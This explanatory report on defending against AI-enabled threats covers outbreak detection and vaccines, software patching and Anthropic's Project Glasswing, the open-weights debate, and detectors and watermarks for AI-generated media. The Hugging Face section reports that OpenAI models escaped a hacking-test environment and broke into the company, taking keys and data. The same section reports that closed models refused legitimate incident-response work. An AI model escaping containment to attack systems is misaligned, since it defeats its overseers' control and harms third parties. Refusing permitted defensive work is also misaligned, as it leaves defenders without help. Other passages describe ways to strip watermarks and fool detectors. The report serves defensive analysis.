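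Its funding is also fragile. The CDC built it with more than $500 million in temporary money, which the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Requests Funding Support NWSS in FY2027* warned would run out on 30 September 2026. The proposed federal budget would cut annual funding from $125 million to $25 million. The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026) reported that several states planned to continue testing anyway, but that more than 100 sites that a private contractor tests for the CDC were at more immediate risk. Data were still arriving in late November. But by then the CDC had raised its threshold for "high" Covid-19 activity more than 75 per cent above its 2024 level, according to Truthout's *CDC Maps Are Downplaying the Current Surge in COVID-19 Infections* (2026), an article critical of the agency. Early detection helps only if officials act on it,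 and a higher threshold could delay them.

### What a three-week delay costs

While an outbreak grows at a steady rate, a delay multiplies the number of infections by:

2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Confirmed Congolese cases rose from 1,000 by 24 June (*Donor dependency and pandemic readiness*) to 4,665 by 12 August (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). That is 2.2 doublings in 49 days, or one every 22 days. At that rate, a 21-day delay multiplies infections by 2^(21/22), or about 1.94.

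Suppose responders could have found an outbreak when 100 people had caught the virus, but found it three weeks later.

| Doubling time | Infections three weeks later | Extra infections |
|---|---|---|
| 22 days (Bundibugyo, June to August 2026) | 194 | 94 |
| 7 days | 800 | 700 |
| 3 days (roughly Covid-19 in many cities in March 2020) | 12,800 | 12,700 |

If the response then works equally well at any size, the rest of the outbreak is larger by the same factor. In practice, a larger outbreak is also harder to stop, because health workers can trace only so many contacts a day.

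The 22-day figure is approximate because the number of confirmed cases depends on how much testing people do. Growth later slowed, with a doubling time of about two months between 12 August and 6 October.

Kenya shows how much easier a small outbreak is to control. A traveller from Congo brought the virus there in early October, and it spread to eight other people. Although no vaccine was licensed for the virus, Kenya found no new infections after 19 October, according to The Standard's *Kenya nears Ebola-free status as vaccine deal targets Bundibugyo strain* (2026). Early detection explains only part of the difference, because Kenya faced a single introduction of a virus that the region was already watching for, whereas eastern Congo had armed conflict and large displaced populations.

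### Protective equipment and cleaner air

Once health workers know about an outbreak, they can slow it before they have a vaccine. Respirators, which are close-fitting masks that filter the air the wearer breathes, trap particles regardless of which virus they carry. The American N95 standard requires the filter material to stop at least 95 per cent of very small test particles. Ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet light can protect everyone in a room. If the air mixes well, doubling the supply of clean air roughly halves the amount of virus people breathe in, though this helps less at close range.

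The protection needed to stop an outbreak from growing depends on how many people each infected person infects. If that number is *R*, measures must cut transmission by at least 1 − 1/*R*, which is a third if *R* is 1.5 and two thirds if *R* is 3.

Ordinary masks alone probably won't achieve the larger cut. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with about 340,000 adults in Bangladeshi villages, giving out free masks and promoting their use. Mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9 per cent. The effect was clearer for surgical masks than for cloth ones. Most people in those villages still wore no mask, and the trial did not test respirators, so it mainly shows what a realistic campaign can achieve with cheap masks. Fewer trials have measured whether cleaner air prevents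 infections in ordinary buildings, and the case for cleaner air depends more on physics and laboratory work.

People can put on a respirator in minutes if they already have one. In March 2020, American health officials estimated that the national stockpile held about 1 per cent of the respirators the country would need in a severe pandemic, and manufacturers could not fill the gap for months. Portable air filters are also quick to install, but improving the ventilation of a country's schools and hospitals takes years. Governments would therefore have to do most of the stockpiling and ventilation work before they knew of a threat.

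Staff also need a reason to wear the equipment. In Mongbwalu, the mining town where the Congolese outbreak first drew attention, four health workers died within four days before anyone had identified the virus. Ebola spreads through bodily fluids, so gloves, gowns and eye protection matter more than clean air, but they protect only staff who are already wearing them when an infected patient arrives. For airborne diseases, air cleaning that runs all day avoids this problem because it works even when no one suspects an infection.

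### The 100-day target

In 2021 the G7 countries endorsed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of the World Health Organization (WHO) declaring an emergency. The fastest Covid-19 vaccine took three times as long. WHO declared Covid-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines for epidemic diseases, had laboratories and manufacturers on standby when WHO declared the Bundibugyo emergency on 17 May 2026. Lurie and Kelland (2026) report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that the Serum Institute of India made enough vaccine substance for the first trials in 14 days. The vaccine came from the University of Oxford and uses the same technology as its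 Covid-19 vaccine.

| Days after WHO's declaration | Covid-19 (Pfizer and BioNTech) | Bundibugyo (Oxford) |
|---|---|---|
| First doses in a human trial | 84 | Within 77 |
| First doses in a trial of whether it prevents disease | 179 | 198 |
| First authorisation | 307 | None by day 198 |

Years of preparation made the first stage fast, but the Oxford vaccine reached its efficacy trial later than Pfizer's had. Conflict and weak local health services would make any trial in eastern Congo difficult. Money was another obstacle. Lurie and Kelland, of CEPI, wrote in August that it needed $128 million in emergency funding to keep its vaccine programme on schedule. Manufacturers have little reason to pay for development themselves, because outbreaks are rare and sales are not guaranteed. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, has partly solved this by agreeing to secure up to 1.5 million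 doses if the trial succeeds. Serum has already made about 620,000.

Vaccines also have to reach people after they are authorised. At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Amodei's claim that defence would take years was too pessimistic about the first Covid-19 vaccine, but fair about protecting most of the world.

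Treatments are further behind. Doctors have no approved drug for Bundibugyo and can offer only supportive care, such as fluids and oxygen. By 6 October, 48 per cent of confirmed patients had died, according to WHO. In January, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the target, concluded in its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) that 100 days was "not yet achievable in many areas". It found that funding had fallen most steeply for treatments. The United States had closed both Project NextGen, a programme for new Covid-19 vaccines and treatments, and a network of research centres working on antiviral drugs.

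### Could an engineered pathogen defeat these defences?

An attacker could choose or alter a pathogen so that existing tests, vaccines and antibody treatments fail. The Congolese outbreak strengthens this objection, since natural differences between two related viruses were enough to make the local test fail. Because of those differences, doctors also cannot assume that Zaire vaccines and antibodies protect against Bundibugyo. An attacker could also release a pathogen in several cities at once, or pick one that spreads before people feel ill.

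Physical barriers are the best defence against a virus with altered proteins. The changes can hide it from a test or an antibody, but a filter will still catch the droplets that carry it. Metagenomic sequencing is also harder to evade than a test for one virus, although scientists may need time to recognise a sequence unlike any they know.

Barriers also make it more likely that a vaccine would arrive in time to help. An outbreak that started with 100 infections and doubled every week would reach about 2 million in 100 days, so even a vaccine that arrived on target would come too late for most of those people. If barriers lengthened the doubling time to 22 days, the total would be about 2,300.

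Nobody has shown that a country could slow a fast airborne pathogen that much for that long. People would have to keep wearing respirators for months, and a more contagious pathogen would require a larger cut in transmission. The barriers cannot help people who die before anyone notices the outbreak, so a pathogen that spreads silently would still do great damage even in a country with full stockpiles.

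## Finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them

Programs that break into computers usually need a flaw in the victim's software. Programmers can repair such flaws, whereas nobody can rebuild people to resist every virus. Once the owner installs the repair, the program fails, even if its author had the best public model. Repairs are also easier to distribute than vaccines, since copying one costs almost nothing. Attackers therefore succeed mainly where no repair exists yet or the owner hasn't installed it.

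### From discovery to installation

Fixing a software flaw takes five steps. Someone discovers the flaw, then someone verifies that it is real and judges how serious it is. The software's maintainers write and test a repair, called a patch, and then release it to their users. Finally, the owner of each affected computer installs the patch.

An attacker needs only the first step and a working exploit. The fourth step can help attackers, because a published patch shows them where the old version was weak. People who find flaws therefore usually keep the details private for 90 days or until about 45 days after a patch comes out, whichever comes first, to give users time to update.

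### The patch that came before EternalBlue

EternalBlue is an exploit for a flaw in Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed it and, according to the Washington Post, used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. The NSA told Microsoft only after learning that someone had taken the exploit. Microsoft then fixed the flaw before EternalBlue became public.

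| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 |
| 14 April | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

WannaCry, ransomware that locked victims' files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts, and estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The government later estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, limited the damage by finding an off switch in the program within hours.

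Every infected health organisation was running Windows without the patch, or a version too old to receive it. The health service's technology agency had told them in March and April to install the patch.

NotPetya looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently. It started in Ukraine and spread to multinational companies, including the Danish shipping company Maersk, which lost up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on the same network.

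Nobody could recall the Windows exploit EternalBlue after it leaked, just as nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak, but the exploit still caused damage because many users had not installed it, and some remained exposed for years. In August 2018, 17 months after the patch, a variant of WannaCry, which spread using EternalBlue, stopped production at factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

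A public model with strong hacking skills would be harder to deal with than a leaked exploit such as EternalBlue. EternalBlue is useless against a computer whose owner has fixed the flaw it exploits, but someone with a model can look for another flaw.

### How fast attack skill is growing

AI models are now acquiring some of the skills that one of the world's best-funded intelligence agencies used to write EternalBlue. AISI tests models with puzzles in which they have to break into a system to find hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time.

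The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the whole attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, in three of ten attempts. A newer version, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, completed it in six of ten, according to The Decoder. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be due to chance.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since done much better than either trend predicted.

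Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, and that no earlier model had completed it. Defenders can use the same skills, because programmers have to find a flaw before they can fix it.

### What defenders found with early access

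Anthropic (2026) gave selected defenders a head start. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which let organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation use Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws while the public had no access to the model. About 50 organisations took part at first. Anthropic added about 150 more in June, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

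Anthropic's partners found flaws much faster than before. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, reports that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems and rated 400 of them serious. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that by October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that partners found between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher. It counts only discoveries, so it doesn't measure how many computers are safer.

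Some partners also fixed the flaws they found. Mozilla fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Businesses without access to Mythos Preview used another Anthropic product, with the weaker Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

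These companies had paid staff to repair their own code, but much of the internet runs on open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and sent the results to their maintainers. The May figures below combine the update with the dashboard that Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, quoted at the time. The November figures come from the current dashboard, where Anthropic (2026) tracks each stage.

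| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired in a released version | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Human work accounts for most of the drop between the rows. Six outside security firms try to reproduce some of the flaws, judge how serious they are and write reports on the real ones. By November the firms had checked 6,376 possible flaws and confirmed 94 per cent of them, but only 1,862 of these had reached maintainers. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reported flaws, almost two thirds of all reported flaws, to maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. More than 20,000 possible flaws had yet to be reviewed by anyone outside Anthropic.

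Maintainers then need about two weeks on average to design a patch for a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. They were already receiving many poor AI-generated reports from other people. The Atlantic Council notes that security reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had doubled in a year.

Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to repair the flaws still open in November. The real time is probably shorter, because some reports are mistaken or trivial and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. But the backlog was growing, and there is no evidence in these figures that a few more months of early access would have cleared it.

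### The dispute over Anthropic's figures

Outsiders have struggled to judge Project Glasswing. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) welcomed the discoveries but objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic does publish a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so anyone can check that the details match once it reveals them.

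The harshest count comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 findings with 217 repairs and calls the result a "staggering failure". The comparison is unfair to Anthropic because the 217 are only the repairs marked in Anthropic's public list of individual findings, while its dashboard shows 629. Also, most of the 37,966 are possible flaws that no maintainer has been told about.

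VulnCheck also found about 1,670 duplicates, and suggests that other people are finding the same flaws and fixing them first. But Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* that many of its reports duplicated its own other findings.

VulnCheck has better evidence about the quality of the reports. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free opt-in service for open-source projects that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The curl project has published the status of 34 of the reports. It decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. One project can't represent hundreds, but curl's maintainers had to assess 25 reports to find six minor flaws. Skipping the outside check speeds up reporting but shifts the work to maintainers, who have even less time than the outside reviewers.

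VulnCheck knows of attackers using only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number could equally mean that defenders found the flaws first, which was the purpose of the project. Attackers never use most known flaws anyway.

### Installing the patch

Anthropic's dashboard tracks flaws only until a patch is released, and the company notes there that users may not have installed the patch widely. Without installation counts, its public record cannot show how much safer the world's computers have become.

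The best evidence on how quickly organisations install patches is older. The 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, an American telecoms company, examined flaws that attackers were known to be using. It found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the affected systems, and that about 8 per cent were still vulnerable after a year. The WannaCry attack began 59 days after the release of a patch for the flaw it used.

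Combining this with Anthropic's average of two weeks for a patch gives a rough idea of which step is most worth speeding up. Suppose a maintainer and an attacker learn of a flaw on the same day. Half of the affected computers would still be vulnerable 69 days later. Using AI to halve the time it takes to write the patch would cut this to 62 days, while halving the installation time would cut it to about 42. Faster discovery wouldn't shorten the wait in this example, because it helps the attacker as much as the maintainer. Under Commey's formula for a head start, faster deployment is also the better choice when the window is short.

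A flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL shows why security fixes can be slow to reach users. Billions of devices use this software to check that they are connecting to the right computer, and the flaw could have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have patched it, but many of those devices have wolfSSL built in, so each manufacturer has to add the new version to its own product before owners can install the fix.

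Automatic updates repair software without the owner having to do anything. Firefox updates itself by default, so most people received Mozilla's 271 repairs without knowing anything was wrong. The operator of a website or cloud service can do even better, because repairing its own servers protects every user at once.

Large organisations often turn automatic updates off, because an update can break other programs they depend on. They have some reason for caution. The faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted Australian banks and airlines in 2024 arrived automatically. NotPetya first spread through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program, so victims who kept that program up to date received it first. A hospital that tests every patch for a month avoids a few bad updates, but it leaves the flaws those patches fix open to attack for that month. The delay becomes more dangerous if attackers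 can write exploits faster with a public model.

### Equipment that nobody can patch

Some computers run software that no longer gets regular patches. Microsoft stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014, so its users had no fix for the EternalBlue flaw until Microsoft made an exception after WannaCry began. Most of the computers that WannaCry infected ran the newer Windows 7, which already had a patch, so neglected updates contributed more to that disaster than unsupported software did. But unsupported software is a large problem today. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, when hundreds of millions of computers were still using it.

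Medical scanners, factory controllers and pumps at waterworks can be harder still to patch. They often run for 15 years or more, and the manufacturer may have closed or stopped supporting them. Even when a patch exists, the operator may have to stop the plant to install it.

Owners of such equipment can keep it off the internet, put it on a separate network, and block all but the kinds of message it needs. These measures don't depend on knowing about a particular flaw, so they also work against flaws that only an attacker has found. They fail when someone connects a laptop to the wrong network. The permanent solution is to replace the equipment, which can take longer than public AI models have existed.

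Regulators can stop the problem from growing. Since 2023, US law has required makers of new connected medical devices to plan for security updates, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to impose similar duties on most digital products from December 2027. Neither law fixes older equipment, such as a scanner that a hospital bought ten years ago.

### Writing software with fewer flaws

Fixing flaws one at a time never ends, so some developers try to prevent whole categories of them. The largest category is memory errors. In older languages such as C and C++, a programming mistake can let a program read or write data outside the space set aside for it, which attackers can use to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Go block most of these mistakes automatically.

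Google reported that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of the security flaws in its Android phone software in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, mainly because it wrote new code in safer languages. It left the old code in place, since people gradually find and repair the flaws there. Leaving old code in place is less reassuring now that models can find flaws that people have missed. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes one that had gone unnoticed for 21 years.

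Rewriting the old code would once have been too expensive for most projects. Anthropic suggests that models like Mythos Preview can help, though people would still have to test the result. Rewriting would also leave many flaws in place. Roughly two thirds of the 95 or so catalogued flaws that Anthropic's dashboard lists by type are memory errors. The rest are mostly logic mistakes, such as a login check that someone can bypass, which programmers can make in any language. The wolfSSL flaw was a mistake of this kind.

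Developers can also reduce how much code strangers can reach. TechRadar reports that Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessarily exposed code in 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, people who had not logged in could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental code that was supposed to be off. After Anthropic reported this, the maintainers put about 20 per cent of the code out of strangers' reach. This protects against undiscovered flaws in that code, but only for people who install the new version.

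### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that carried out thousands of actions over a weekend and accessed some internal data and several of the company's passwords and access keys. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the models it hosts.

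Hugging Face then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material, which was full of real attack commands, to leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked it. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that Hugging Face said they "refused a large part of that work".

The company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. It reconstructed the attack in hours and estimated that this would usually take days. By running the model locally, the company also kept the intruder's data and its own passwords in-house.

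Hugging Face did not yet know that the intruder was a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models had gotten out of an environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills.

Hugging Face concluded from the investigation that defenders should have a capable model they can run themselves and should test it before an emergency. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

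The case is limited evidence for open weights. GLM-5.2 read the logs after the break-in, but engineers stopped the intrusion by closing the flaw, rebuilding the affected machines and cancelling the stolen keys. Hugging Face also owns the hardware and employs the people needed to run a large model, which few hospitals do.

Closed developers can partly remove this obstacle by lifting safeguards for people they have vetted. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access for vetted security professionals. CNA reports that the first level covers incident response and the analysis of malicious software, which Anthropic's models had refused to do in July. Organisations still have to apply, and applying after intruders are in the network is probably too late.

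### The open letter and Anthropic's answer

That month's industry letter in favour of open weights also argued that defenders need models as strong as the attackers' and that open models let more people find and repair flaws. More than 70 companies had signed it, by CBS News' count. They acknowledged that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but asked governments not to respond with a ban.

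Amodei replied for Anthropic days later, disputing the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. He wrote that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". Anthropic had already warned in its May update that if someone released a model like Mythos Preview without strong safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software far more cheaply than before. In June it expected many other companies to have such models within six to 12 months.

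Anthropic and the letter's signatories agree that defenders need strong models, but disagree about whether attackers should be able to get the same models at the same time. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that neither side dealt with the case of open models that have dangerous hacking skills, though the industry expects such models within a year. Anthropic supports open models without dangerous capabilities, and the letter left readers to work out what should happen once open models have them.

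The signatories could have objected that under selected access, a government can cut off defenders who depend on a closed model but not those who have already downloaded a model's weights. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that in June the US government banned access to Mythos worldwide, then lifted its restrictions at the end of the month.

### Do defenders with equal models come out ahead?

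After the Hugging Face case, the consultant Brian Williamson argued in an opinion article for CEPA, an American think tank, that AI defence matches AI offence as long as safeguards don't hinder defenders. He cites the cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger, who observes that attackers and defenders begin by examining a network in the same way. She expects AI to help defenders more in the end.

The claim is plausible for finding flaws. If both sides have the same model, the defender can search the code before releasing it, while the attacker has to wait for the release. Mozilla's experience supports this. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think that defenders who control important software may have needed only a few weeks.

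Defenders can fix flaws more easily when they control the affected software. Mozilla owns its code and can send repairs straight to its users, and Hugging Face could close the flaw in its own servers. A small hospital uses software that other people wrote, on equipment it can't easily update, and a better model doesn't give it a patch that the manufacturer hasn't written. With a model equal to the attacker's, such a defender can match the attacker on the first step, but the other four remain as slow as before.

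Defenders also have to deal with every serious flaw, while an attacker can choose one. Anthropic's list of possible flaws grew by almost 15,000 between May and November, partly because it was searching more projects. There is no sign yet that the supply is running out. If a model as good as Mythos Preview became public tomorrow, its users could search the same open-source code and find some of the flaws still waiting for review.

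The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence either way about what would happen with public weights. Epoch AI notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI can still police its use.

In the long run, defenders with good models may well win. Developers could find most flaws before releasing software, write more of it in safer languages and update every copy automatically. Attackers would then be using models that developers had already used to check the software. This requires developers to keep searching with models at least as good as the public ones, and owners to retire old equipment. The danger is greatest in the years before that, when a model can find flaws in old software faster than people can fix them.

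Astral Codex Ten expects criminals with open models to do billions of dollars of damage in those years, but it expects governments to act long before the internet becomes unusable. Governments probably would act, but they couldn't withdraw the model, and computer owners would still have to install the patches. The WannaCry attack made headlines around the world and gave every Windows user a reason to install a free patch, yet 46 days later NotPetya used the same flaw to attack computers that still hadn't been patched.

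## Detecting AI-generated content and proving what is real

Some attacks exploit people's trust in a familiar voice or an ordinary-looking photograph rather than a software flaw. Public AI models can now imitate both, so defenders have built tools to distinguish AI-generated content from other content. A classifier examines a finished item and estimates whether AI made it. A watermark is a hidden signal that software adds while a model generates the content. Signed provenance is a verifiable record attached to a photo or recording that shows where it came from and how it was changed.

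### How well people do without tools

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated content from human work. Most scored close to 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing. They did best with voices, where all three estimates were clearly better than chance, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text.

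The review probably misses some real ability to detect AI-generated content. Two people who rated applications to a physical therapy course identified AI-written statements with at least 97 per cent accuracy, but Ramos's method classifies a study of two people as inconclusive. About a dozen of the reviewed studies had 21 or fewer participants.

The advantage with voices may not help against fraud. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people listened to recordings of scam calls, some by humans and some by AI. They classified only 37.5 per cent correctly, although about 40 per cent of them had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes. The sample is too small for the exact figure to mean much, but the result gives no sign that they could hear the difference.

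AI-generated images become harder to recognise as generators improve. In one study that Ramos reviewed, people recognised 64 per cent of AI-generated images overall, but only 29 per cent of those from FLUX.1-dev, a model with public weights. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted deliberately difficult pictures with an average accuracy of 54 per cent and improved little with repeated attempts.

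### Classifiers

A classifier takes an image, a clip or a piece of text and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The user chooses a threshold, such as 0.5, and flags everything above it. Classifiers learn from examples of real and generated content to detect the traces that generators leave, such as unnatural regularities in fine texture. Of these tools, only classifiers can identify an unmarked fake from a public model, because they don't need any cooperation from the person who made it.

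The main weakness of AI-content detectors is content from generators they were not trained on. *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (2026) tested a detector that recognised more than 92 per cent of real videos in all but one case, but was consistently poor at catching fakes from unfamiliar generators. It had learned the traces of three programs for altering faces and lips. A detector like this tends to mistake new fakes for real videos.

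*CivicBench* (2026), a study of AI-generated political video, found that every detector it tested lost accuracy on videos unlike its training data. The researchers also altered clips to fool the detectors, changing each pixel by at most two shades out of 256. Two detectors built to resist such changes then caught only 30 and 35 per cent of the generated clips in a test set that included output from OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1.

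Some results look much better. *Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos via Explicit Forensic Features and Temporal Modeling* (2026) reports 93.8 and 89.4 per cent accuracy on two video collections that its detector was not trained on. But the researchers used the first for validation, so it is a less independent test, and both collections predate today's video generators.

Tests on fakes from social media are probably the best guide to how well detectors work in practice. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises one such test, on deepfakes shared in 2024. No commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy, and open-source detectors lost about half their AUC. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random real item, which is 0.5 for guessing. A nearly perfect detector that loses half its AUC is therefore no better than guessing.

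Commercial detectors also did best in *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), which compared 36 detectors on 100 difficult images. General-purpose AI models came next, and most open-source detectors trailed. Because 79 of the images were fake, a program that called everything fake would have been 79 per cent accurate, so the researchers ranked the detectors with a measure that gives such a program a score of zero. The set had only 21 real images, so one false alarm changes a detector's measured false-alarm rate by almost five percentage points. The test therefore cannot distinguish a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of real images from one that wrongly flags 4 per cent.

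Public weights both help and hinder classifiers that detect AI-generated content. Defenders can download a new generator and produce as many training examples as they like. But they can start only after its release, and users can then train the generator further, which may change the traces it leaves in its output. Attackers can also test their fakes in private against an open-source detector, as they can test phishing messages against a public spam filter.

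### Why half the flags can be wrong

A difference of a few percentage points in the false-alarm rate matters a great deal when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 items, of which 100 are synthetic. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the synthetic items and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9,900 real ones, so it flags 90 synthetic items and 99 real ones. Only 90 of the 189 flags, or about 48 per cent, are correct, and a platform that deleted everything flagged would remove more real items than fakes.

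If *b* is the share of items that are synthetic, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of real items that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are correct = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table keeps *d* at 90 per cent.

| Share of items that are synthetic | Correct flags if 1% of real items are wrongly flagged | If 5% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 2% |
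| 1% | 48% | 15% |
| 10% | 91% | 67% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% |

Reducing false alarms improves the reliability of flags more than catching more fakes does. In the platform example, catching every synthetic item would raise the share of correct flags only from 48 to 50 per cent, while halving the false alarms would raise it to about 65 per cent.

The same detector is more useful to a newsroom that checks only clips people have already questioned than to a platform that scans everything, because a larger share of the newsroom's clips will be fake. The platform needs a further check before it acts on a result. If people do little better than chance when they judge by eye, they can't provide that check. A reviewer could instead ask for the original file or look for other recordings of the same event. A second classifier may add little, because both classifiers may struggle with the same heavily compressed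 video.

As AI-generated content becomes more common, a larger share of detectors' flags will be correct, but each flag will be weaker evidence that someone is trying to deceive people. Many phones now use AI to edit ordinary photographs, so a detector may correctly flag a holiday picture that still shows what happened.

### Watermarks

A watermark avoids most false alarms because its detector looks for a signal that somebody deliberately put there. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually has several good options. In one common method, the software uses a secret key to divide the possible tokens into two halves, then slightly favours one half. The detector uses the key to count the favoured tokens in a text and reports whether there are too many to be a coincidence.

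If a watermark favours half of the possible tokens, ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 favoured ones. The chance of it containing 130 or more is less than 1 in 10,000. In an ordinary message of 20 tokens, the chance of 13 or more is about 13 per cent, so short messages cannot carry a reliable watermark. For images, Google's SynthID adds a pattern too faint for people to see.

A watermark identifies only content from generators that add one, so a missing watermark doesn't show that an item is real. Rewriting or translating a text can also remove its watermark. Bengio and colleagues note that skilled people can strip watermarks or deceive detectors, and that open-weight models make this easier.

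### Why a public model undoes a watermark

The developer of a closed model runs the software that chooses each token or pixel, so it can watermark every user's output. Users of an open-weight model run that software themselves and can leave out the watermarking step. The original public code for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, added an invisible watermark that users could disable by deleting a line of code. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is why watermarks for closed language models can't be directly applied to public ones.

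Researchers have tried to train a watermark into the weights, so that the model favours certain tokens whatever software runs it. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the methods available in early 2025 and found that none reliably survived the changes users commonly make to public models, such as further training, merging two models, or compressing one to run on cheaper hardware.

Newer watermarks last longer when a model is trained further. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) presents a watermark that is embedded in particular parts of a model. The researchers set the detector to wrongly flag about 1 per cent of unmarked texts, then trained the models further on ordinary web text, as an adversary who didn't know the watermark's location might. After 1,000 training steps, the detector still recognised 60 per cent of the marked texts from one model and 66 per cent from another, compared with less than 20 per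 cent for one older method. *OpenStamp* (2026) also presents a more durable watermark, but every watermark in its tests weakened with further training.

A watermark that survives in 60 per cent of texts would catch many people who never tried to remove it. It would do little against a determined person, who could generate new versions until the detector found nothing or switch to a different model. Because users can remove watermarks, Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer who publishes a model cannot enforce labelling of its output. Even a watermark that nobody could remove would be missing from the models people have already downloaded.

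### Certifying originals

The alternative is to mark authentic media instead of fakes. When someone takes a picture, the camera calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it, together with details such as the time, using a secret key stored inside the device. Anyone can use the matching public key to check which maker's device signed the file and whether the file has changed since. An editing program can add its own signed entry, so the record lists each change. Most cameras and programs that do this use Content Credentials, a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

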